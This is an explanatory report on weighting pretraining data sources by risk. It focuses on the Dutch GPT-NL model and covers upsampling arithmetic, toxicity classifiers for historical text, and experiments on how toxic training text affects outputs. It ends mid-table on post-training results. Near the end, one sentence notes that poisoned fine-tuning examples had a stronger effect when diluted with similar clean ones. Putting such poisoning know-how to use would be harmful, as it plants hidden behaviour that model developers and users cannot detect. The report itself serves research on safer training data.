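# Weighting pretraining data by risk: how mixture weights are set and whether they reduce harmful outputs

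## What a data mixture is and what weighting by risk means

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large corpus, which normally combines many sources, such as web crawls, books, newspapers, court rulings and computer code. The data mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each source. Developers choose these shares. For example, they can train on a small encyclopedia three times and use only half of a web crawl.

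Weighting by risk is one way to set mixture weights. The developer rates each source for how likely it is to have a bad influence on the model's output, then repeats the riskier sources less than the others. The risky text stays in the corpus, but the model trains on it less. GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, uses this as a safeguard, and its developers documented the practice in 2026.

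### Tokens, weights and upsampling factors

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next piece. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the right piece slightly more probable. Repeating this over a trillion or more pieces produces a base model. Pretraining treats slurs, phone numbers and mathematical proofs alike as text to predict, so the make-up of the corpus matters for safety. Developers teach the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in a later stage called post-training.

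A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. A token can be a single letter, part of a word or a frequent string of characters. *System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-NL's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The team trained it from scratch because existing multilingual tokenizers often represent Dutch poorly. Two tokenizers will give different counts for the same book, so token counts from different projects are only roughly comparable.

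Tokens are also the unit in which developers budget. They settle on a total number of training tokens and give each source a sampling weight, which is its share of that total. All the weights sum to 1. A source has a fixed size, however, so its weight also determines how often the model goes through it. That number is the upsampling factor:

upsampling factor = (sampling weight × total training tokens) / tokens in the source

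If training draws more tokens from a source than the source contains, the model reads some or all of the text more than once; if it draws fewer, some of the text goes unread. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes an experiment with two sources, a fact-dense one of less than a billion tokens and a web crawl of more than a trillion. In nearly every run, the model read the small source repeatedly and did not finish the crawl.

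Suppose a developer trains on 100 billion tokens and has a newspaper archive of 10 billion and a web crawl of 300 billion. With a weight of 0.25, the archive supplies 25 billion tokens, so its upsampling factor is 2.5. The crawl supplies the other 75 billion and has a factor of 0.25, so three quarters of it is not used. Sampling in proportion to size would give the archive a weight of about 0.03.

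Now the developer decides that the archive is risky and cuts its weight to 0.10, so the model reads it once instead of two and a half times. The weights must still sum to 1, so the crawl's weight rises to 0.90 and it supplies the missing 15 billion tokens. Whether the change makes the model less harmful depends partly on what that additional crawl text contains.

### Weighting by quality came first

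Developers were weighting sources by their judgement of quality years before risk came into it. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-3. As its developers explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they sampled more often from the datasets that they considered better, and accepted "a small amount of overfitting" as the price. (Overfitting means learning particular texts too closely.) Their figures, for a run of 300 billion tokens, make a good test of the identity above:

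| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share by size | Sampling weight | Factor, computed | Factor, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Common Crawl, a scrape of the public web, made up four fifths of the available text but three fifths of the training mixture. Wikipedia's share of the mixture was about five times its share of the available text. The identity reproduces most of the printed factors. Rounding can explain the gap for Wikipedia, because its weight of 3% and size of 3 billion are both coarse figures. Rounding cannot explain the gap for WebText2, a collection of linked web pages, so at least one of the three numbers printed for that source must be wrong.

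Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, followed GPT-3's example with 22 sources. One full pass over their corpus includes the English Wikipedia three times, the medical papers of PubMed Central twice, and Pile-CC, their own extract from Common Crawl, once. Pile-CC's share fell from 27.5% of the raw text to 18.1% of the finished mixture only because the developers repeated most of the other sources.

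Gao and colleagues also measured how much of each source was profane, and found most of them less profane than Pile-CC. By early 2021, the corpus therefore had both quality weights and a harm measurement for every source, but they did not use the measurement to set the weights. They said they preferred to document troubling content and let other developers decide what to do about it.

Later work has continued to weight data by quality. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, researchers trained a separate model on each source, gave more weight to the sources whose models did well, and aimed for at most six repetitions in a run of a trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used web text already sorted into quality tiers, repeating the best tier and removing the large medium-quality pools entirely by setting their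 upsampling factor to zero.

### GPT-NL and its safeguard

Three Dutch organisations make GPT-NL: TNO, which does applied research; SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The project has a budget of €13.5 million in public money. Pretraining ran from June to December 2025 and produced a model with 26 billion parameters. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that five organisations began trying a beta version in late February 2026, for work such as drafting government letters in plain language.

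GPT-NL's difficulty is a shortage of Dutch text. In an early set of slides, Lensink, its product manager, gave a target of at least 500 billion Dutch tokens. The team ended up with about 61 billion, of which roughly 36 billion are in the public corpus and 25 billion come from news publishers and other partners who licensed their text.

The project's own legal rules account for much of the gap. The team accepts only text that it has permission to use or that carries a permissive licence. It excludes Wikipedia because the site's licence would require anyone who builds on the text to share the result on the same terms, and the team assumes that a trained model might count as such a result. Strict licence checks on seven Common Crawl releases left 37 million words of usable web text.

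The developers wanted a quarter of the tokens in the main part of training to be Dutch. Dutch made up under 6% of their data when training began and 11% after more data arrived, so they could reach 25% only by repeating Dutch text. According to de Oliveira Filho and colleagues' overview of the run, the model was trained on about 447 billion Dutch tokens, roughly seven times the number available. A developer who must repeat text on that scale also has to decide which text to repeat most, and risk is one consideration in that decision.

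*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), which presents the public part of the data, describes the safeguard. Each collection first passes through filters, and software then removes personal data, harmful language and duplicates. The team then analyses the collection's risks and may reject it as a result. If they keep it, the analysis is one of the "core indicators" of how much they will upsample it, and high-risk datasets "can generally be expected to be upsampled less" than low-risk ones. Their stated aim is to lower the chance that a model trained on the corpus will generate harmful output.

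The commitment to upsample risky text less is loose. Van Oort and colleagues do not say how much less, and they report no experiment on the effect. If the developers repeat a safe Dutch collection seven times and a risky one four times, they have kept to the practice but still upsampled the risky text.

Historical archives are the collections most obviously affected. Van Oort and colleagues write that these archives contain a lot of harmful content, but that they kept them for what they record about Dutch culture. They advise other developers to inspect this material before choosing a sampling strategy. TNO's project page for GPT-NL lists "excluding harmful content" among the criteria for its data, although the corpus paper says these archives were kept. Repeating such text less often is a compromise between dropping the source and treating it like any other.

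A source's risk level differs from its quality label, which rates how accurate and well written it is. A well-written newspaper archive full of private citizens' names can carry more risk than an automatic video transcript full of errors. The metadata that GPT-NL publishes for its collections partly separate the two, with a quality rating of high, medium or low and separate written notes on personal data and on harmful or biased language. For instance, the entry for the Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal, the Dutch language institute, has a medium quality rating and a note that swear words and insults occur in its subtitles, newspapers and magazines.

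### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful output" covers several problems, and there is no reason to expect one change of weights to affect them all equally.

Toxic language, such as insults, slurs, threats and sexual abuse, is the most visible kind of harmful text. It appears in particular words and sentences, so a developer can estimate the rate of harmful text in each source by running a classifier over it. When developers measure harm in a corpus, they mostly measure toxic language.

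Bias is harder to locate because it can lie in how often words appear together across a whole corpus. In the Pile, Gao and colleagues found that "military" and "criminal" appear disproportionately in sentences with "he", that "married" and "little" appear disproportionately in sentences with "she", and that "radical" often appears beside "muslim". Few of those sentences need be offensive, so a source with almost no harmful text can still add to the skew. Bias can also arise because many groups of people hardly appear in any large corpus. Giving less weight to a source because it contains harmful text could make this worse if the source also contains those groups' speech.

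The worry with personal data is that the model memorises someone's address or phone number and later reproduces it. According to *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the Dutch privacy organisation Privacy First, the team deleted email addresses and phone numbers because they add little to a model's factual knowledge. Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents by hand after the automatic clean-up and found nothing the software had missed, though they warn that the sample is small. If the sample was random, about 3% of documents could still contain leftovers. The upsampling factor matters more directly here than the weight, because it is the number of times the model will see a phone number that survives in one document.

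Dangerous knowledge is information that would help someone do things like build a weapon or break into a computer system. It can be accurate, well edited and polite, so a filter for offensive language would pass it and a quality label might well favour it. Van Oort and colleagues list harmful language, bias, personal information and low quality as their concerns, but not dangerous knowledge. The omission matters because their corpus includes 48 billion English tokens of open scientific publications. Nothing in how they describe the safeguard supports extending it to this kind of harm.

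### Three claims behind the safeguard

Weighting by risk reduces harm only if three separate claims are true.

For weighting by risk to reduce harmful outputs, the sources that developers rate high-risk must be more likely to cause such outputs than the sources they rate low-risk. Whether they are has to be tested, and GPT-NL's risk analysis gives some reason for doubt. It counts low quality as a concern alongside harmful language and personal information, so a collection could in principle be rated high-risk because of scanning errors.

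The risk ratings change the weights, but developers also set weights to reach language targets, favour good writing and use the data they have, and any of these aims can override a risk level. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues name detected language and quality as the two variables that guide GPT-NL's mixture. If risk had a separate influence, it should be visible in the upsampling factors.

Weighting by risk can reduce harmful outputs only if changing the weights changes what the model produces. Even when the ratings are accurate and the weights follow them, the model has still trained on the risky text, possibly several times. Testing whether the weights affect the outputs requires comparing models that differ in their mixture and in as little else as possible, and the result may differ between slurs and phone numbers.

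## Rating the risk of each source

To weight sources by risk, a developer must first rate the risk of each one. People can read and judge samples, or a classifier can score every text to estimate how much of the source is harmful. GPT-NL relies mostly on people. Both methods make mistakes, and misrating a source matters more than wrongly filtering one document because it changes how often the model trains on an entire collection.

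### How GPT-NL rates a collection

Van Oort and colleagues first talk to the people who created or collected a dataset and record what they learn about its background. They then check the dataset against three guidelines: it must be useful for the model, its licence must allow commercial use, and it should not contain a large amount of harmful or biased text.

Next, the team runs a representative sample through the first three stages of the curation software, which tidy the characters and spacing, detect the language, and apply heuristic filters (simple rules for removing junk). An example configuration in *System Architecture Document*, the project's volume on data curation (De Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025), drops a document if digits make up more than 20% of it, if it has fewer than 50 characters, or if more than 90% of its lines are bullet points.

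The software ranks the sampled texts on 16 dimensions. Five are languages (Dutch, English, German, Frisian and Danish) and 11 are heuristic measures, such as duplicate lines and minimum length. Members of the evaluation team then read examples from different score ranges, especially texts that only just pass. This gives them an idea of the worst text the filters let through and helps them find thresholds that do not suit the collection. For example, the language detector may give a dialect a low score for Dutch, so the default threshold would remove text the team wants to keep.

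After adjusting the thresholds, the team filters the whole collection to remove personal data, harmful language and duplicates. According to de Oliveira Filho and colleagues, the harmful-language stage uses classifiers such as a Dutch hate-speech model and a version of HateBERT, an English model. Their design also requires the software to log why it removed each item and to keep the removed text so the team can restore it.

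The risk analysis comes last. The team uses the background information and what they saw during inspection to consider how the collection could harm a model through harmful language, leftover personal information or low quality. They then reject the collection or give it a risk level.

It makes sense to put the analysis at the end, because the rating then applies to the cleaned text that the model will train on. The inspection is weaker. The team chooses texts to read by their language scores and by measures such as length and repetition, which have little to do with harm. A fluent page of racial abuse could score well on all of them and never come near a threshold. The sample run also stops before the harmful-language stage, so the inspectors do not see that classifier's borderline cases. Van Oort and colleagues do not mention using the classifier's scores in the risk analysis. The software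 already records those scores for the text it removes or changes, so calculating a harmful-text rate for each collection would take little extra work.

### Why the archives stayed in

A high risk level does not by itself determine how a source is used. Four Dutch archives supply about 1.7 billion tokens, a little under 5% of the Dutch text in the public corpus. Van Oort and colleagues concede that the archives had a "questionable result" on harm and bias, but prioritize their historical value.

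Outside experts had made a similar argument in September 2024, when seven of them attended the project's two sessions on bias. Baten, Blok and colleagues (2025) report that the group discussed removing antisemitic texts, which might make the model less likely to discriminate against Jews. But the model must also be able to explain the Holocaust, so the group suggested exempting heritage organisations' material on it from such a filter. The archives in the public corpus contain no such material, because every work in them is at least 100 years old and so predates the Holocaust. But the reasoning behind the exemption would also apply to records of colonial rule.

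The experts also warned that changing how much text by or about particular groups a model is trained on can overcorrect, and that removing street slang can leave the model unable to recognise how some people write. GPT-NL counts low quality as a risk, so a rater who treats slang as poor Dutch could cause the same problem by giving sources that contain it a lower weight.

### What GPT-NL published about risk

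Van Oort and colleagues write that the public corpus comes with metadata on each dataset's potential risks and the risk level it received. GPT-NL's guide to the metadata describes no field for a risk level, though it does describe a relevance rating and the quality ratings and written notes mentioned earlier. The guide's example entry, for the Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal, has no such field either, but that collection belongs to the private part of the corpus. Entries for public collections could still include risk levels, or GPT-NL could add them later, since it says it is still collecting metadata for some of these collections.

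The notes are a poor guide to risk levels because they describe the original content, while the risk analysis takes place after curation. GPT-NL warns that curation may have dealt with many of the concerns. An outsider therefore cannot work out the result of the risk analysis from the notes, or check whether riskier collections received lower upsampling factors. Baten and colleagues promised datasheets on the datasets at the end of training and "decision sheets" on the design choices at the end of the project. These would be a natural place to publish the risk levels and the criteria for them.

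### Automatic scores for old text

Experts have no fixed scale for judging risk, so one may rate a source "high" and another rate it "medium", and nobody can read billions of tokens to check the ratings. A classifier applies the same test to every text, which makes sources easier to compare, but only if it works equally well on all of them.

Old text is hard to rate for toxicity. GPT-NL takes several collections from Common Corpus, a very large body of openly licensed and public-domain text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier built for modern web text on a sample of that corpus. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters or words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors also make toxicity classifiers less accurate. Lists of banned words were no more reliable. In one dataset of historical newspapers, the researchers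 found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

They therefore built Celadon, a classifier for this kind of text. They took 2 million samples from 13 heritage datasets in nine languages, including 100,000 in Dutch, and had the language model Llama 3.1 score each one from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. Four dimensions cover bias concerning race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and the fifth covers violence. A score of 0 covers neutral mentions, 1 implied bias, 2 clearly stated bias, and 3 open promotion of hatred or calls for violence. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these labelled samples. It scores 100,000 texts in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

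The researchers add up the five scores and classify a text as toxic if the total is 7 or more, mildly toxic if it is 4 to 6, and harmless if it is 3 or less. The exception is a text whose total of 3 comes from a single score, which they classify as mildly toxic. They set these thresholds leniently to avoid losing historical material.

Celadon's accuracy is easy to overestimate. On disability bias it agrees with Llama for 98.5% of the test texts, but about 98% of the training texts score 0 on that dimension, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Arnett and colleagues point this out and prefer a weighted accuracy that accounts for the imbalance, which is between 70% and 75% on the five dimensions. Both measures compare Celadon with Llama, so they don't show how often it agrees with people. Humans annotated only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose a model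 and refine its instructions.

American newspapers and books, French books and Italian texts had the highest scores, mainly because of low but nonzero scores for violence. Llama was sensitive to any description of a violent event. On each of the other dimensions, generally fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0. A developer who ranked sources by total score would therefore largely be ranking them by how much violence they describe, and would penalise newspapers and histories for their subject matter.

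This affects far more of GPT-NL's data than just the Dutch archives. Three public-domain collections, which include American newspapers and books, supply about 157 billion of the 207 billion English tokens in its public corpus.

### Different corpora, different harms

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) address the newspaper problem with three labels instead of two. "Toxic" text promotes harm, "topical" text discusses it neutrally, and everything else is "safe". A guide to buying drugs online is toxic, while an article on drug policy is topical. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label 3 million web pages for each of five kinds of harm. The pages came in equal numbers from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora made from it, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label.

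| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Toxic, total** | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| **Topical, total** | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

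Common Crawl and FineWeb have almost the same total toxic content and would probably get the same risk level. Yet Common Crawl has more than twice as much toxic sexual content, and FineWeb has nearly twice as much text that encourages self-harm, extreme dieting and similar behavior. Moving weight from one to the other would reduce one harm and increase another, so a developer needs a separate rate for each kind of harm before combining them into a risk level.

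The topical row shows how much the definition matters. A classifier that could not tell discussion from promotion might flag up to 14.5% of FineWeb and 7.5% of Common Crawl. FineWeb would then look much riskier, mainly because it contains more news, health and legal pages.

Mendu and colleagues checked their method on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Of the pages it called toxic, 87% were toxic (its precision), and it found 79% of the toxic pages (its recall). Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had a precision of 80% but a recall of only 51%. Mendu and colleagues' method did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 61%, because it confused news reports of hateful acts with hateful text.

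GPT-NL uses a version of HateBERT. On a larger test set labelled by GPT-4 Omni, HateBERT found 29% of the toxic pages before further training on the new labels and 78% after. GPT-NL's version has had different additional training, so neither figure applies to it directly, but the gap shows how much a classifier can miss when its training data do not match the text it judges.

### Correcting a flagged rate

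Precision measured on one collection of text may not hold for another. Roughly a third of the 491 test pages were toxic, compared with perhaps a few percent of ordinary web pages. When harmful text is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even if only a small share of harmless texts is flagged.

Risk classifiers can rate many harmless documents as severe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) scored a large sample of documents from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, with the classifier from SafeLM, an earlier safety project. The classifier rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and it rated 1.0% of the sample severe. When another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rated 975 of those severe documents, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, search engine spam, chemical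 safety sheets and computer code.

The researchers also had Claude re-rate 1,000 documents with scores of 3 or 4, and it judged three of them severe. They did not re-rate any documents with scores below 3, so the audit does not measure how many harmful documents the classifier misses in that range. It also compares two models' ratings, without human judges.

These figures are enough to correct the flagged rate, using this identity:

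true rate = (share flagged × share of flagged texts that are harmful) + (share not flagged × share of unflagged texts that are harmful)

In a million documents from this corpus, the classifier rates 10,000 as severe. If 2.7% of those ratings are correct, 270 of the documents are severe. The classifier gives another 37,000 documents a score of 3 or 4, and at a rate of three severe documents per thousand, these add about 111. The total is roughly 380 severe documents, or 0.04%, compared with the classifier's figure of 1.0%.

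If just one in a thousand of the remaining 953,000 documents were severe, they would add another 953 severe documents, more than twice as many as the audit found. A developer who audits only the flagged documents can therefore correct for false alarms but cannot establish the true rate of severe documents.

If the classifier made the same errors everywhere, the correction would change every source's rate without changing their order, and the ranking would survive. But false alarms such as safety sheets and computer code cluster in particular sources. Suppose that a developer audits two sources and finds the following:

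| | Technical manuals | Web forum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts flagged | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful, among flagged texts | 5% | 60% |
| Rate after removing false alarms | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Harmful, among unflagged texts | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Rate after adding misses | 0.3% | 1.7% |

After correction, the forum is more than five times as risky as the manuals. The developer would have down-weighted the wrong source by relying on the raw scores, which put the manuals at twice the forum's risk.

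An audit therefore has to sample each source separately and include texts that the classifier did not flag. Estimating how much harmful text the classifier missed takes the most reading. If a reader finds nothing harmful in 300 unflagged texts, the true share could still be as high as 1%, and ruling out a share of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 texts. For most projects, it is sensible to have a classifier score everything and have people read these samples, using the owners' background information to interpret what they find.

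How much the errors matter depends on what the developer does with the scores. Minder and colleagues could accept many false alarms because their method only attached a short moral comment to each flagged document. When a developer weights data by risk, a false alarm makes the model train on useful text less often.

### When to split a source

A single rating suits a source only if the source is fairly uniform. The entry for the Instituut voor de Nederlandse Taal has one quality rating for six sets of text, which include medieval literature, transcripts of telephone calls, newspapers and recordings of people reading aloud. A single risk level would fit few of these sets well. According to GPT-NL's published notes, the swear words come mainly from one set, while the possible personal data are in conversations. The medieval texts may contain words that are no longer acceptable.

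An average can also waste good text. Suppose that a newspaper archive has 10 billion tokens. Nine billion are news reports, of which 0.1% is harmful, and one billion are readers' letters, of which 8% is harmful. The archive's overall harmful-text rate is 0.89%. The developer had planned to repeat it four times but now considers it risky, and has two options:

- Repeat the whole archive only twice. The model trains on 20 billion fewer tokens, including 178 million harmful ones.
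- Keep the reports at four repetitions and use the letters once. The model trains on 3 billion fewer tokens, including 240 million harmful ones.

Splitting the source avoids more harmful text and gives up less than a sixth as much training data.

Splitting a source works only if the developer can separate the parts by something already in the records, such as the publication, the decade or the type of text. If the harmful passages are spread evenly, every part will have a similar rate, and the developer has to treat individual documents instead. The difference between parts must also be too large to be due to chance. In samples of 500 texts from each part, a difference between five and ten harmful texts could easily be chance, but a difference between five and forty could not. Very small parts are rarely worth a separate rating unless they contain something serious, such as medical files.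 Baten and colleagues mention that GPT-NL did not accept whole datasets of under 10 million words.

Large collections deserve the closest look. Municipal council documents make up 14 of the 36 billion Dutch tokens in GPT-NL's public corpus, so one rating determines the treatment of almost two fifths of the Dutch text. Some of these documents may also appear in two other government collections, because the team removed duplicates only within each collection. If those collections have different risk levels, a document that appears in both gets two ratings, and the model trains on it more often than either upsampling factor indicates. Removing duplicates across collections before rating them would prevent this.

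## What giving a risky source less weight does to a model's outputs

The most direct test of whether a source's weight affects a model's outputs would be to train several models on the same number of tokens, giving one risky source a different weight in each. No known experiment has done this for text by reweighting whole sources according to risk. The closest experiments remove sources entirely or add known amounts of toxic or benign text. Base models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text usually produced less of it, but after post-training, the models trained on more toxic text sometimes produced less.

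### Removing one source at a time

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models to test common but mostly untested beliefs about training data. They sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and trained nine models of 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out a different group each time. Each model then continued three sets of prompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to detect toxic text and to answer questions. The table gives each model's change relative to one trained on the full Pile.

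| Group removed | Share of the data | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Academic | 12.9% | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Code and maths | 19.1% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
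| Legal | 9.0% | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Web and book text had the largest effect on both toxic generation and toxicity detection. These sources also had the highest concentrations of toxic text, so a rating based on measured toxicity would have identified them. Rating sources by quality would have led to the wrong choice, because the books had the most toxic content and some of the best writing.

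A source's size was a poor predictor of its effect on toxic generation. Common Crawl is about four times as large as Books in this corpus, but removing it reduced toxic generation only a third as much as removing Books did. Wikipedia supplied 2% of the text, and removing it raised toxic generation by 4.2. Reducing the weight of a safe source may therefore increase toxic generation nearly as much as reducing the weight of a risky one decreases it. GPT-NL leaves Wikipedia out for licensing reasons, so it may have lost some protection unrelated to its risk levels.

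The differences in the table are less certain than they look, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. Their score for toxic generation appears to be the average percentage change across the three sets of prompts, since that calculation nearly reproduces the printed figures. When Books was removed, more than two thirds of the drop in this score came from prompts about gender, race and religion. The toxic share of continuations for those prompts fell from 4.6 to 4.0, a drop smaller than either figure's margin of error (0.7 or 0.8). Removing Common Crawl made the model slightly more toxic on nontoxic prompts.

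Removing a source is also a cruder test than down-weighting it, because it compares only two weights, the normal one and zero. When a group is removed, the shares of all the others rise in proportion, so the result depends on what remains. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should protect a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining and curb toxic output by other means.

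### Adding 4chan text in steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the share of toxic text in a training corpus. They used C4 as clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, as toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the corpus from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. For each of the six mixtures, they trained two models of about a billion parameters with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training).

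The test used 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains benign and hateful statements, and the hateful ones target 13 demographic groups. RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished passages meant to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2, an older model. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

The base model without 4chan text scored 41.40 on Toxigen and 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts. With 10% 4chan text, the scores were 49.50 and 46.08. Dividing each increase by ten gives the slopes:

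Toxigen: (49.50 − 41.40) / 10 ≈ 0.8 points per percentage point of 4chan text

RealToxicityPrompts: (46.08 − 31.15) / 10 ≈ 1.5 points per percentage point of 4chan text

A developer who cut a source like 4chan from 4% of the training tokens to 2% could therefore expect the scores to fall by about 1.6 and 3 points. The slopes may be somewhat too shallow, because Li and colleagues may have overstated 4chan's share of the tokens. They report a share of 25% for the largest corpus, but if 20.1 billion of its 25.7 billion tokens were C4, the share was 22%. If they overstated every share to the same degree, the true slopes are about 15% steeper.

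### What the slopes predict for a milder source

Few developers would include anything as toxic as 4chan, but the slopes can also be used to estimate the effect of giving an ordinary source less weight. The Dutch archives in GPT-NL's public corpus contain about 1.7 billion tokens. If the developers repeated them four times instead of seven, the model would train on 5.1 billion fewer archive tokens, or 1.1% of its 447 billion Dutch training tokens. Even if every word in the archives were as toxic as 4chan, the slopes predict a reduction of only about 0.9 points on Toxigen and 1.7 on RealToxicityPrompts. If one word in twenty were that toxic, the reduction would be less than a tenth of a point on either test, which is too small to detect.

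That estimate assumes that harmless text replaces the archives. In the earlier example, a newspaper archive's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.10 and a web crawl's rose from 0.75 to 0.90. If 3% of the archive and 1% of the crawl are harmful, the harmful share of the mixture falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, and the slopes predict reductions of about 0.2 and 0.4 points. If 4% of the crawl is harmful instead, which is close to what Mendu and colleagues found for Common Crawl, lowering the archive's weight because of its risk rating raises the harmful share from 3.75% to 3.9%.

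The slopes also may not hold for milder text. The calculation treats a harmful passage in an old newspaper as equivalent to the same number of tokens from 4chan. But 4chan posts share a recognisable style, and a model might learn to write that way mainly when a prompt looks like a forum post. Insults scattered through ordinary prose could have a weaker effect per token or a more general one, but nobody has measured which.

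The models in the experiment were also much smaller than GPT-NL. They had about a billion parameters, while GPT-NL has 26 billion and trained on far more text. Larger models may be better at separating toxic from ordinary writing, or they may reproduce rare toxic text more readily.

The lower end of the range is particularly uncertain. Mendu and colleagues classified 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic, so the "clean" model had probably seen some toxic text. The experiment therefore did not test cutting a small toxic share to zero. Its smallest step was also five percentage points, more than the harmful-text rate of most corpora, and the slope could be quite different within that step.

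### A fixed-budget test with images

An experiment on image generators gives some idea of how the slope might change. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections with different proportions of unsafe images, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results.

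| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output | Rise per percentage point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | – |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.3 |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.3 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.2 |

The effect grew fastest at small shares and had nearly levelled off at the largest. If toxic text works in the same way, a slope averaged over 0 to 10% understates the true slope near zero by a factor of about three and greatly overstates it near 10%. Halving a small harmful share would then have a larger effect than Li and colleagues' figures suggest, and halving a large one would have a smaller effect.

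Friedrich and colleagues also separated the effect of unsafe images' share of the mixture from the effect of repeating them. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 7.9 million and another of one million. The model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller one 26.2%. A third model trained on one million images, 1.2% of them unsafe, as in the larger collection. It saw each image about 26 times, compared with three for the model trained on the larger collection, but its unsafe rate of 21.5% was not significantly different from that model's 20.6%. For this kind of harm, unlike for leaked phone numbers, the unsafe share of the mixture mattered more than how often the model saw each unsafe image.

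Changing the mixture affected the share of unsafe images only on prompts designed to provoke them. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the mixture. Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts also contain provocative text, so the slopes for language models may overstate the difference an ordinary user would notice.

These results are for images. A smaller share of the data also does not always have a smaller effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers strengthened the effect of poisoned fine-tuning examples by diluting them with similar clean ones. Deliberately planted examples are a special case, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every kind of harm falls smoothly as the share of harmful data falls.

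### Bias

Evidence on bias comes from much smaller models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models on about 100 million words and measured how often they scored a stereotyped sentence higher than its opposite. Removing the toxic sentences from the corpus reduced the models' bias more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences, so the reduction was not due only to having less text.

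Trhlik and colleagues added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. This clearly reduced bias, whereas duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences had only a small effect. Changing how often each source repeats cannot create the missing sentences, so if mentions of men outnumber mentions of women in every source, as they do in many corpora, no set of weights will balance them.

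### Preference training reversed the result

Most people use models that have been post-trained, and Li and colleagues found that their toxic mixtures produced the less toxic models after post-training. They tried two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The table gives the toxicity scores after post-training.

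| 4chan share | Toxigen after SFT | Toxigen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after SFT | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 28.00 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 26.21 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 25.78 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 25.81 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 26.39 | 15.97 |

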